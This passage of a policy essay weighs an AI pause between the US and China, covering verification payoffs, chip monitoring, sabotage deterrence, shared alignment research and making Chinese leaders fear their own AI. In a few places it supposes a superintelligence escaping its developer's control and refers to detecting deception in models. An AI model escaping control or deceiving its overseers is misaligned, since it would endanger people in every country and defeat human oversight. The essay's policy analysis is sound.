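The history of biological weapons is a worrying example. President Nixon ended America's programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who later moved to America, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

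Yet the Soviet Union gained little from breaking the treaty. It never used its biological weapons against the United States, and in 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people nearby. America also kept a nuclear deterrent, so Soviet cheating did not leave it defenceless. A pause on AI would be riskier if superintelligence could overcome that deterrent, and safer if a cheating country was likely to destroy itself. Unlike the anthrax leak, though, a superintelligence that escaped the cheater's control would kill Americans too.

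An American pause could be conditional. Washington could announce a three-month stop and resume if Beijing did nothing in return. With a seven-month lead and a secure model, America would probably still be ahead at the end. Americans would also learn something about China's intentions, provided they could tell whether China had really stopped.

### Checking whether China has stopped

Verification means finding out whether a country is keeping an agreement. It doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a country that secretly races gets 4 if nobody notices. If its rival notices early, the rival races too and both get 1. With a chance *d* of early detection, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice if *d* is above one third.

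Detection has to come early, though. If inspectors discovered the project only after it had produced a decisive advantage, the cheater would still get its payoff of 4. A system that catches every violation after a year could be worse than one that catches half of them within a week.

Governments could start by monitoring the large groups of chips needed to train the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may remain relatively easy. It is harder to prove what the chips are doing without revealing secrets. An inspector who could confirm that a Chinese data centre was not training a superintelligence might also learn how DeepSeek trains its models, and Chinese inspectors could learn similar things about OpenAI. Researchers are looking for ways to confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible.

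Monitoring data centres would also become less useful over time. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train an equally capable system, and better ways of spreading training across many sites would make a project easier to hide. An agreement that inspectors could enforce in 2027 might be unenforceable in 2040. It could still be worthwhile if researchers used the years in between to make AI safer.

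A country can use verification to detect cheating by its rival, but it needs some other measure to deter it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions, but say that few people have worked out detailed proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour deterrence through sabotage. Under their scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would disrupt any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles.

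Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether threats to attack a rival's AI project would help. A well-defended project might resist cyberattacks, so that only missiles could stop it. A government could also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a superintelligence was being trained there. Deterrence might gain a few years, but throughout that time two nuclear powers would be ready to attack each other's computers.

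Rival countries can cooperate in some ways without trust or inspections. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think countries could likewise share solutions to the alignment problem, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. If American researchers found a better way to detect deception in a model, giving it to DeepSeek would make Americans safer. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, so a government that wanted to win might keep those secret.

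### Making China afraid

Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, proposes making China "properly scared" of AI. This would address two of the four premises. If Chinese leaders believed that their own superintelligence could kill them, they would be less likely to build it and less likely to see American restraint as a trick.

The equal-risk claim helps opponents of a race make their case to Beijing in a way it doesn't help supporters. A warning that Chinese AI is especially dangerous sounds like an insult from a competitor. But Chinese leaders could accept that any country's superintelligence might escape, including America's, without conceding anything about China that Americans don't concede about the United States.

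Americans may be the wrong people to deliver the message, given how Chinese commentators received Amodei's essay. Chinese scientists would be more credible, and some already give similar warnings. The public can also become alarmed suddenly. As Smith points out, surveys had shown for years that many AI researchers thought their work could cause human extinction, and several had resigned over safety before Coxon did, but it was his resignation that reached the wider public.

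A Chinese leader who fears losing control of China's own AI has a reason to stop, but one who mainly fears an American superintelligence has a reason to go faster. American officials encourage the second fear when they talk about keeping their lead. Detailed reports of accidents in both countries would be more useful than general warnings, because Chinese engineers could try to reproduce the failures in their own models.
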